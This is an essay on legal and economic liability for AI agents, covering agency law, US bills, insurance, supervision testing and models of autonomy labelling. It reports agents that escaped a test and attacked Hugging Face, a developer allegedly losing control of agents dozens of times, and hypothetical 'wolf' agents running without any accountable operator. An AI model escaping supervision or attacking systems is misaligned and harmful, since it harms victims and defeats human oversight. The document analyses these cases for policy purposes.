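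He also sees a problem with the standard of care. Under agency law, an agent with special skills must take more care, so an agent built to buy food might have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same job. Although this seems fair, it could lead wealthy developers to avoid specialised products and leave them to smaller companies that make less reliable ones.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, start from the fact that AI has no intentions. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so people might escape them by handing a task to an AI program. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they argue for objective standards, which judge conduct by how a reasonable person would have behaved. In a passage that Kolt quotes, they say nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

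Suppose the café had employed a part-time buyer who carelessly ordered almond milk and put it on the oat shelf. The café would normally be liable because she was its employee. On Ayres and Balkin's view, replacing her with an agent shouldn't leave an injured customer worse off. This sensible minimum resembles Widen and Koopman's proposal to hold a computer driver to the standard of a careful human. It doesn't settle how the café and the developer should split the damages, a question that wouldn't arise with a human buyer because there would be no developer.

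Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, is wary of relying more on tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, to decide who pays for harm caused by AI. Courts decide after the harm, one case at a time, and different juries can reach different conclusions about the same product, so a company building a general-purpose model can't be sure in advance what the law requires of it. It also can't anticipate everything its customers will do. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, licensed and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

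Ball's concern is strongest when a customer deliberately does something harmful with a general tool. It is much weaker when an agent gets an ordinary job wrong and nobody misused it, as in the café. Certification might prevent more injuries than lawsuits do, but it wouldn't pay the hospital bill of someone injured by a certified agent. Broader protection from liability than Ball proposes would therefore need another source of compensation.

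Other writers think the present law is too weak for the more dangerous cases. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes changes that would make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that important gaps remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, however, told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to deal with new situations (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), but he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

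### Bills that would move the cost

Two older bills in Congress take opposite approaches. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*. Injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue.

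Under this bill, a deployer would count as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, so a café owner who only turned off approvals should avoid a developer's liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law if the victim sued afterwards, which the firm thinks may be unfair to defendants.

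The bill would also bar contracts from waiving rights or unreasonably limiting liability for harm caused by an AI system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. This would apply to contracts between a developer and a deployer as well as to those with consumers. The European directive protects only the injured person from such terms, so a developer there might still use a contract to recover its costs from a business customer.

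Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would make an AI developer immune from civil liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, the developer would have to publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about its known limitations and the ways it fails. It could withhold some trade secrets, but not those relevant to safety. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

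A developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. If it missed the deadline and the missing update caused harm after that date, it would lose its immunity.

Under the RISE Act, a patient injured when the antibiotic software only advises her doctor could sue the doctor but usually not the developer. If the software makes the decision, the developer might not get this protection, because the bill defines a professional as someone who exercises independent judgment when using such tools. The customer with the nut allergy could still sue the developer of the café's AI, since running a café isn't a licensed profession under the bill.

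This would attach liability to a role, because whether the developer pays would depend on who was using the product and whether that person was exercising judgment. The result is strange for the patient, who has one fewer party to sue, while the developer's disclosures go to the doctor and the public. A doctor who has read about the product's weaknesses may avoid some mistakes, but the patient can't choose a better-insured developer.

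Neither bill has become law. Undated summaries on the website PolicySoup still place the *AI LEAD Act* in the Judiciary Committee and the *RISE Act of 2025* in the Commerce Committee. The RISE Act was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025. As of June 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent.

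Newer proposals followed after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as holding companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. That would leave ordinary carelessness to existing law.

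Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The bill is aimed at people like the injured customer, who have no contract with anyone in the chain.

A draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on the final wording, it could override California's AB 316, which prevents defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself. Defendants in California might then be able to use that argument again.

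### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's account that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

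The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* responds to the idea that the agents had gone rogue by calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Foreseeability is the argument that AB 316 leaves open to defendants. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). That reply could hurt the company in court, since a problem that every lab has identified is hard to describe as unforeseeable.

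The case tests whether a developer is liable for agents it had lost control of. The question is unusually clear here because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so it can't blame a deployer or a customer. But the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and it wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. A victory would therefore establish little about how much a developer owes the victim of an attack, and Hugging Face might have to bring its own claim for its cleanup costs.

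The harder case is one in which no one can be held accountable for the harm. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would judge AI systems by their risk and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. They compare these systems to animals. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, because it does limited damage and has a clear owner. A system that prioritises emergency patients is a pit bull, whose owner needs closer regulation. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and modified is a fox. Wolves are dangerous systems that nobody oversees or answers for.

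Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents escaped supervision, but California identified their owner and sued it within four months, which makes them look more like escaped pit bulls. A true wolf might be an agent that earns its own money, pays for its own computing and has no identifiable operator. AB 316 wouldn't help its victims, because it bars defendants from using an excuse and there would be no defendant. In Europe, the product liability directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover because no one is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

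## How liability changes what developers claim

Courts and contracts determine who pays after an AI agent makes a mistake, but developers know most of the rules before they sell the product. A developer that expects to pay for mistakes may build a different product, charge a different price, or tell buyers that a person must supervise it. Economists have modelled these choices, mostly for cars, robots and medical software. In several of their models, the best liability rule depends on whether buyers judge the product and themselves correctly.

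### A ten-dollar mistake

Suppose a developer sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices (the numbers here are invented). The agent makes a mistake on one invoice in 1,000, and each mistake costs $10,000, so the expected loss is $10 an invoice. The developer can sell the agent in two tiers. In the autonomous tier, the developer pays for mistakes. In the supervised tier, the buyer must check every invoice, at $2 each in staff time, and pays for any mistakes the check misses.

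If the check catches 60% of mistakes, the remaining loss is $4 and the total cost is $6, so supervision is well worth having. If it catches only 10%, perhaps because one clerk approves hundreds of invoices a day, the remaining loss is $9 and the total cost is $11, so it would be cheaper not to check.

When buyers know these figures, the developer has a reason to pick the cheaper tier. With a 10% check, a buyer would pay up to $11 an invoice to escape the supervised tier. The developer can accept the $10 loss, charge an extra $10.50, and leave both sides better off. With a 60% check she would pay only $6, so the developer would lose money by accepting liability and sells the agent as supervised. (The $11 assumes that her contract really forces her to check. If she could skip the check without consequences, escaping the tier would be worth only $10 to her, and the developer would gain nothing.)

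Now suppose the buyer believes that the agent errs once in 5,000 invoices. She expects to lose $2, or $1.80 after a 10% check, so the supervised tier seems to cost her $3.80. She won't pay more than that to avoid supervision, but accepting liability would still cost the developer $10. The developer therefore disclaims autonomy, even though supervision wastes money. The same happens if she knows the error rate but wrongly believes that her clerk catches 60% of mistakes, because she would then pay only $6.

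The developer doesn't have to lie in either case. It only has to leave the buyer's mistake uncorrected.

### Buyers who overrate their own attention

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models buyers who misjudge their own attention. A policymaker first divides liability between manufacturer and user. The manufacturer then chooses how autonomous to make its AI and what to charge, and the user decides whether to buy.

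The AI handles a share π of situations alone. In the rest, the user must step in, which costs her effort k and may cause harm because she isn't fully attentive. Her attention, m(π), falls as the AI becomes more autonomous. If H is the expected harm when she steps in and c is the cost of developing the AI, the total cost to society when everybody uses it is:

(1 − π) × [k + H(m(π))] + c(π)

As autonomy rises, the user steps in less often but does it worse. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that only human intervention causes harm and that the drop in frequency outweighs the drop in quality, so expected harm falls.

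Some users are sophisticated, meaning that they know their attention drifts. Others are naive and expect never to cause harm, so they will pay only for the effort the AI saves them, which is πk. A manufacturer that wants to sell to everyone charges that price. If users bear a share α of the harm, its profit per user is:

πk − (1 − π)(1 − α)H(m(π)) − c(π)

The middle term is the harm the manufacturer pays for. If users bear all the liability, α is 1 and the term disappears. Naive users won't pay extra for a safer product, so the manufacturer then has no reason to care about harm and builds too little autonomy. At this price, the manufacturer builds the right amount only if it bears all the liability.

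The manufacturer can also charge more and sell only to sophisticated users. The division of liability then has no effect on autonomy, since these users will pay less for the product if they bear more of the harm. But naive users go without the product, which is a loss to society because the AI outperforms them.

Obidzinski and Oytana illustrate this with an example in which a quarter of users are naive and each intervention costs the user 40. The profit figures are based on the manufacturer charging what a naive user would pay.

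| Autonomy | How often the user steps in | Harm when she does | Development cost | Total cost to society | Profit if users are liable | Profit if the manufacturer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

High autonomy is best for society, and the manufacturer prefers it only when it is liable. This looks like a good argument for manufacturer liability, but the manufacturer can also change its price. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that it would earn 2 by selling the high-autonomy version only to sophisticated users, at 42. By the same arithmetic, it would earn 5.5 by selling them the low-autonomy version at 26, an option they don't discuss. Manufacturer liability would then leave autonomy low and a quarter of users without the product, at a total cost of 44.5. When users are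 liable, the total is 41. (The example also has a small slip, since sophisticated users who bear the harm would pay only 14 for the low-autonomy version, not the 16 it assumes. Correcting this cuts the profit of 11 to 9, which still beats 7.)

In an extension of the model, users can choose to pay more attention, at a cost. Everyone is sophisticated in this version. A user increases her attention until a little more effort would cost her as much as it saves in expected liability:

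−(1 − π) × α × H′(m) = the cost of slightly more attention

The left side grows with α, so users who bear more of the liability are more attentive. It shrinks as π rises, because staying alert is less worthwhile when the event is rare. The best rule here is that the manufacturer pays nothing, because sophisticated users already pay less for a dangerous product and bearing the liability keeps them alert.

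So the argument for manufacturer liability in this model depends on users being naive. It also concerns the autonomy a manufacturer builds into a product rather than the autonomy it claims, because users can see exactly how autonomous the product is and a false label would not mislead them.

Liability can also reduce autonomy. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) study semi-autonomous products in which the AI, too, can harm strangers. They find that charging firms more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can reduce excessive autonomy and benefit society, even when it discourages research. They also include the risk of disasters too large for any firm to pay for in full. In a later version, they add that regulation can control that risk better than liability.

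### Buyers who overrate the machine

The buyer who thinks the invoice agent errs one time in 5,000 has a form of automation bias. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models this as an overestimate of the AI's accuracy. In the model, the AI only gives advice, such as whether a patient has cancer, and the user decides how hard to think about the consequences of acting on it. The manufacturer chooses the AI's true accuracy, q, but the user believes it is a higher value, q̃.

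If users judge a system's accuracy correctly, they should bear all the liability. They then put the right amount of effort into their own judgment, and the manufacturer invests the right amount in accuracy because users will pay what an improvement is worth. With automation bias, users make too little effort however the law divides liability. The manufacturer's investment is also distorted, because it responds to the accuracy users perceive. The manufacturer invests too much if perceived accuracy rises faster than true accuracy, since users then overpay for improvements, and too little if perceived accuracy rises more slowly.

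Making the manufacturer bear part of the liability can help, but Obidzinski and Oytana find that it doesn't always. Oddly, one way it can help is by leading the manufacturer to make the AI less accurate, so that users rely on it less and think harder.

In their formula, the bias is (q̃ − q)/(1 − q), the overestimate divided by the true error rate. The invoice agent is 99.9% accurate, but the buyer believes it is 99.98% accurate. The overestimate is only 0.08 percentage points, but that is 80% of the true error rate of 0.1%. When an AI is very reliable, even a slight overestimate of its accuracy can therefore lead a buyer to greatly underestimate the risk of error.

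Obidzinski and Oytana add that a monopolist has no reason to correct its customers. A competitor might, at least about its rival's product.

How common this bias is seems to depend on the job, so legislators would be unwise to assume the same bias for every product. In research that Obidzinski and Oytana review, managers relied too heavily on AI advice, social workers in child protection showed no significant bias, and radiologists relied too little on the AI's predictions. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, in which every participant followed a guide robot towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

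### Buyers who can't see the developer's effort

Even an unbiased buyer usually can't observe how much a developer spent on accuracy. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) builds its model around this problem. In the model, a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses an AI that sometimes hallucinates, producing confident but false output. She can pay for a check that catches a hallucination with some probability.

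If the professional is liable for harm to third parties, she checks when checking is worthwhile and chooses sensibly between safe and risky actions. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because buyers won't pay for improvements they can't see and the developer doesn't pay for the harm. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the professional may check too little and take too many risks because the developer pays for the harm.

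De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the professional liable is desirable only if it gets her to check the AI's output, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves, while a statute that assigns liability by a fixed label would keep the old one.

In the model, better checking by professionals can lead to a less accurate AI, because a liable developer's incentive to improve accuracy is proportional to the share of hallucinations that checking misses. If professionals catch 60% of them, the incentive is only 40% as strong as it would be with no checking.

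De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer pays only if the professional did her checking. This rule suits many cases but is hard for a court to apply, because it would need evidence that she really checked, beyond a record that she clicked "approve".

### A ceiling on autonomy without liability

A developer may limit autonomy for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models a provider that sells a menu of AI products. Each has a price, an interface for instructing and monitoring the AI, and a ceiling on how much of a task the user can delegate. Users differ in how much they gain from delegating, and the provider can't tell who gains most. During a task, the AI either stops or offers to continue, depending on how reliable it judges itself to be. The user then decides how much of the remaining work to hand over, up to the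 ceiling.

A user gets a payoff of 1 from doing the task herself. If she delegates it, her average payoff is x − 1/(κθI), where x is her gain from error-free delegation, θ is the AI's reliability on this task, κ is the general precision of the technology, and I is the richness of the interface. She wants to delegate only if this payoff is at least 1. The AI offers to continue whenever it is at least 0, because Caro-Burnett assumes that the AI's objective leaves out what she could have achieved alone. If x is 2 and κ times I is 1, she would want a reliability of at least 1, but the AI offers to continue at 0.5. She can't observe its reliability, so she must decide based on the average of all the cases in which it would offer.

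In the most profitable product menu, users who gain more from delegation buy products with higher ceilings and richer interfaces. The provider keeps the ceiling low on cheaper products partly so that these users don't buy those instead.

Caro-Burnett's model doesn't include liability. Caro-Burnett mentions only in the conclusion that the cost of offering autonomy could include expected liability, and adds that the provider may limit autonomy even when expected liability is low. A low limit on a cheap product's autonomy therefore doesn't prove that its developer fears being sued. The developer may want to sell the expensive version. Similarly, price rather than liability may explain why Mercedes and BMW dropped Level 3.

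### Strangers, insolvency, regulation and bonuses

So far in the invoice example, the buyer or the developer has borne every loss. Now suppose the mistakes hurt strangers, who recover only 30% of their losses from the buyer, perhaps because her clerk's check makes her look careful. If the check catches 10% of mistakes, the supervised tier costs her $2 per invoice for checking and $2.70 in damages, so she would pay at most $4.70 to avoid it. If accepting liability means compensating strangers in full, it costs the developer $10, more than the buyer would pay, so the developer disclaims autonomy. The strangers are left with $6.30 in uncompensated losses per invoice.

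Insolvency has the opposite effect. A developer with only $1,000 can't lose more than that on a $10,000 mistake, so accepting liability costs it about $1 an invoice. It will claim autonomy even when a check would catch 60% of mistakes and the supervised tier would be cheaper overall. Buyers who don't look at its accounts might pay up to $6 for this nearly worthless promise. If the buyer can't pay, the developer might have to make up the difference. According to Obidzinski and Oytana, the economists Hay and Spier found in 2005 that this could be the best available rule for products whose users can't afford to pay for the harm they cause.

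Extra regulation of autonomous products can also change how a developer labels its agent. If complying costs $2 an invoice, the autonomous tier costs the developer $12, more than the $11 that even a well-informed buyer would pay. The developer will then sell the agent as supervised, as some medical developers may do to keep their software exempt from device rules. To avoid this, the regulation would have to make the agent safer. If complying halved the agent's mistakes, for instance, the autonomous tier would cost only $7, and the developer would still claim autonomy.

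Payment can reward autonomy too much. Suppose a third party pays the buyer an extra $5 for each task done without a person, as American insurers pay clinics for autonomous eye screening. With a 60% check, the autonomous tier is then worth $11 to the buyer, and the developer will sell it even though supervision would save $4 an invoice.

### The reviewer as a shield

A developer can mislabel a product by including a disclaimer that a person supervises it when nobody is really in a position to, or by claiming that it can work alone when it still needs somebody to catch its mistakes.

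False disclaimers are attractive because the person asked to check an AI's output can be blamed for its errors, even if the check is useless. Htin calls this person a "liability sponge", an idea close to Elish's moral crumple zone. For example, a hospital may buy an AI because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, and then ask doctors to verify its findings. Social workers who use software to predict child abuse can be blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is harmed, or for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

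The law often gives developers more protection from liability when a human oversees the system. *Explainability matters* (2025), on liability in healthcare, argues that keeping a human in control reduces manufacturers' liability, even if a system sold as needing supervision leads people to follow its output in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when an agent is built from many parts, the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty memory or search component is not.

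False claims of autonomy cause harm by persuading buyers not to check the system's work. If the invoice developer advertises its agent as fully autonomous but its contract leaves losses with the buyer, the buyer may stop a check that catches 60% of mistakes. Her cost then rises from $6 to $10 an invoice, and she finds out only after the first bad payment. A company can also combine a false claim with a false disclaimer by telling buyers that its system is autonomous and telling regulators that it isn't, as Tesla's critics say Tesla did.

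### Liability that follows actual control

The most direct way to make labels matter less is for courts to ignore them. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. When a robot harms someone, the operator pays if only the operator was careless, and the victim bears the loss if only the victim was. If both were careless, the usual negligence rules apply. If neither was, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

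The manufacturer's incentive is simple to work out. Guerra and colleagues write the expected loss as (wz/r) × p × L. Here w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how active the victim is, p is the chance of an accident given how careful they both are, L is the loss, and r is what the manufacturer spends on research. When everyone else is careful, the manufacturer wants to minimise:

r + (wz/r) × p × L

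The total of research spending and expected loss is lowest when r² equals w × z × p × L. If that product is 100, spending 10 on research leaves an expected loss of 10, for a total of 20. Spending 5 leaves a loss of 20, for a total of 25, and spending 20 also brings the total to 25. Because the manufacturer bears the research cost and all the remaining losses, it chooses the amount that is best for society, even if buyers don't recognise or value safety.

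Under this rule, an operator who takes reasonable care never pays damages, so she may use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers charge a per-use fee equal to the expected loss. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to install logs and cameras, since they escape liability by proving that the operator was careless. Victims would find such evidence much harder to obtain.

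In the invoice example, who pays depends on what counts as careless. American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, under which a person is negligent if she skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The check costs $2. If it catches 60% of mistakes, it prevents $6 of losses, and a buyer who skips it is careless. If it catches 10%, it prevents $1, so she isn't careless and the developer pays the whole $10. The result is the same whether the contract uses the word "supervised" or "autonomous", and the buyer's beliefs about the error rate no longer affect who pays.

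This is a big improvement on assigning liability by label, provided the developer can't define carelessness in its contract. If a court treated every breach of the manual as negligence, the developer would be shielded from liability again, because it could demand vigilance that no clerk could maintain. Guerra and colleagues admit that nobody has tried their rule. They leave several complications for later work, including poorly functioning markets and courts that can't observe how careful people were. They also exclude robots that need no operator, for which the rule becomes strict liability with a defence if the victim was careless.

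Other proposals help decide who had control. *Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten, 2024) would define a defect by how much control the producer and the user each had and how aware they were of the risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a user's failure to intervene shouldn't excuse a developer whose design kept the user from seeing what the system was doing. Yao would not treat missing logs as neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging, which removes an obvious way to avoid liability.

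### Testing whether supervision works

A court applying any of these rules to the invoice agent needs to know what share of the agent's mistakes the clerk's check catches. Waiting for real mistakes would be slow. If the agent gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong, it would take about 50,000 invoices to produce 50 mistakes. An auditor could instead slip 50 false invoices into the clerk's normal work. A check that catches 60% of mistakes would find about 30 of them, and one that catches 10% would find about five, so even this small test would tell the two apart. The auditor would have to keep the timing secret, because clerks who know they are being tested are likely to pay more attention.

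Developers may not want to run such a test. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that can divert money from developing a product to investigating its harms. A regulator can act only after the launch, and can fine the firm only if somebody has proved harm. If the expected harm is small enough that the regulator would allow the product anyway, the firm has no reason to investigate, since proof would only bring a fine. A developer that finds its buyers catch 10% of mistakes is in a similar position, because it has produced the best evidence against its own label. Testing would probably have to be compulsory, or a condition of something developers want, such as permission to use the word "supervised".

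Htin proposes broader duties. Organisations that use AI would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can actually do. For example, a judge might have to record her reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score, much as a radiologist might read a scan before seeing the AI's result. Reviewers would also have to practise on failures. If an AI caused unexplained harm, courts would presume its developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

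A critic might worry about that last part more in practice than in principle, because producing paperwork is easier than getting reviewers to pay attention. A developer could follow every step of a standard and still sell a product whose reviewers miss nine mistakes in ten. The share of mistakes reviewers catch would be better evidence than compliance with the standard.

### Insurance and limits on marketing

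Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of the developer that has only $1,000. An insurer that expects to pay $10 per invoice will charge at least that much, so the developer can no longer accept $10 of expected liability while bearing only $1 of it. If a check would catch 60% of mistakes, the developer goes back to selling the agent as supervised. Insurers also have reason to demand test results, and Htin notes that they can collect accident data that individual firms might hide.

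But insurance can't create a duty to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that how much insurance can regulate depends on how far liability extends. If the law leaves losses with the clerk's employer, insuring the developer achieves little. A requirement to insure only products labelled autonomous would give developers another reason to avoid that label, and would encourage false disclaimers. An insurer that charged every developer the same premium would also give none of them a reason to improve.

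Marketing restrictions, such as Britain's ban on marketing that confuses drivers about whether a car can drive itself, help prevent false claims but usually not false disclaimers. A regulator could also treat "supervised" as a factual claim and require evidence that ordinary buyers catch a reasonable share of the system's mistakes when supervising it.

Of these remedies, testing seems the most useful to start with. Without a measured catch rate, a court can't judge whether skipping the check was careless, an insurer can't price the risk, and a regulator can't tell whether the label is misleading.

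### Does liability deter useful products?

Galasso and Luo (2019) review the evidence in *Punishing Robots* and find that the effect of heavier liability on innovation is more complicated than critics usually suggest. The usual objection is that it will keep good products off the market, especially those of small firms. The business scholar Michael Porter, for example, wrote in 1990 that American product liability was extreme and uncertain enough to slow innovation.

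They start with a simple model of a firm deciding how hard to work on a new technology. Its effort is:

(bN − bO) + (rO − rN) × H

Suppose a firm would earn 0.5 from a new technology and 0.3 from its old one, before liability costs. If the new technology cuts the chance of injuring somebody from 0.3 to 0.1, doubling the liability cost of an injury from 0.5 to 1 raises the firm's effort to develop it from 0.3 to 0.4. If the new technology instead raises the chance of injury from 0.1 to 0.3, the same doubling cuts that effort from 0.1 to zero. Liability therefore encourages inventions that are safer than the technology they would replace and discourages more dangerous ones.

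The evidence roughly fits this. Galasso and Luo describe a study by Viscusi and Moore of large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Firms with higher expected liability insurance costs spent more of their resources on research, except where those costs were very high. This is only a correlation, and large manufacturers of the early 1980s may be a poor guide to AI start-ups.

Galasso and Luo found that when American states capped some of the damages that patients could win for malpractice, patents for medical devices fell by 15% on average, though the most valuable patents weren't affected. The fall was largest in the fields where doctors faced the most claims, which suggests that doctors at risk of being sued had been demanding safer equipment. This supports leaving some liability with users, as Obidzinski and Oytana would predict for sophisticated users, but it works only if users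 understand the risk well enough to ask for something better.

Liability seriously damaged the market for medical implants. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and had much more money. DuPont won every case, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million, although it had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material. Other suppliers left the market. Galasso and Luo, who excluded the technologies involved in the lawsuits, found that implant patents fell substantially over the next five years compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of such materials from most liability if they had no part in designing, making or selling the implant.

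The parallel with AI is fairly close. A company that publishes a free model or a small software tool may earn almost nothing from an agent someone else builds with it. If every injured person could sue every supplier, some suppliers might reasonably withdraw. That is a reason to make one company liable to victims, as Britain does with self-driving cars, rather than to exempt everyone.

Small firms are also more exposed to bad luck. A firm whose agent pays 2,000 invoices a year expects two mistakes, costing $20,000. In about one year in 20, it will have five or more and lose at least $50,000. A firm that handles two million invoices expects 2,000 mistakes, and its actual number will rarely differ from that by more than 5%. Both lose an average of $10 an invoice, but only the small firm could go bankrupt by chance. It can pay for insurance against this risk. Exempting small firms from liability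 would be riskier, because a large company could then sell its least reliable agents through a small one.

The form of liability also matters. Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because paying for every downstream misuse could stifle open-source development, though this is an argument, not a measured effect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, worries about a "perfection tax": if developers had to pay whenever a safety feature failed to work as intended, they might do better to leave it out. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning. This protects developers who add imperfect safeguards, but it also gives them a reason to lower consumers' expectations. Courts would have to reject "a person must check every result" as an adequate warning if no one could actually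 do it.
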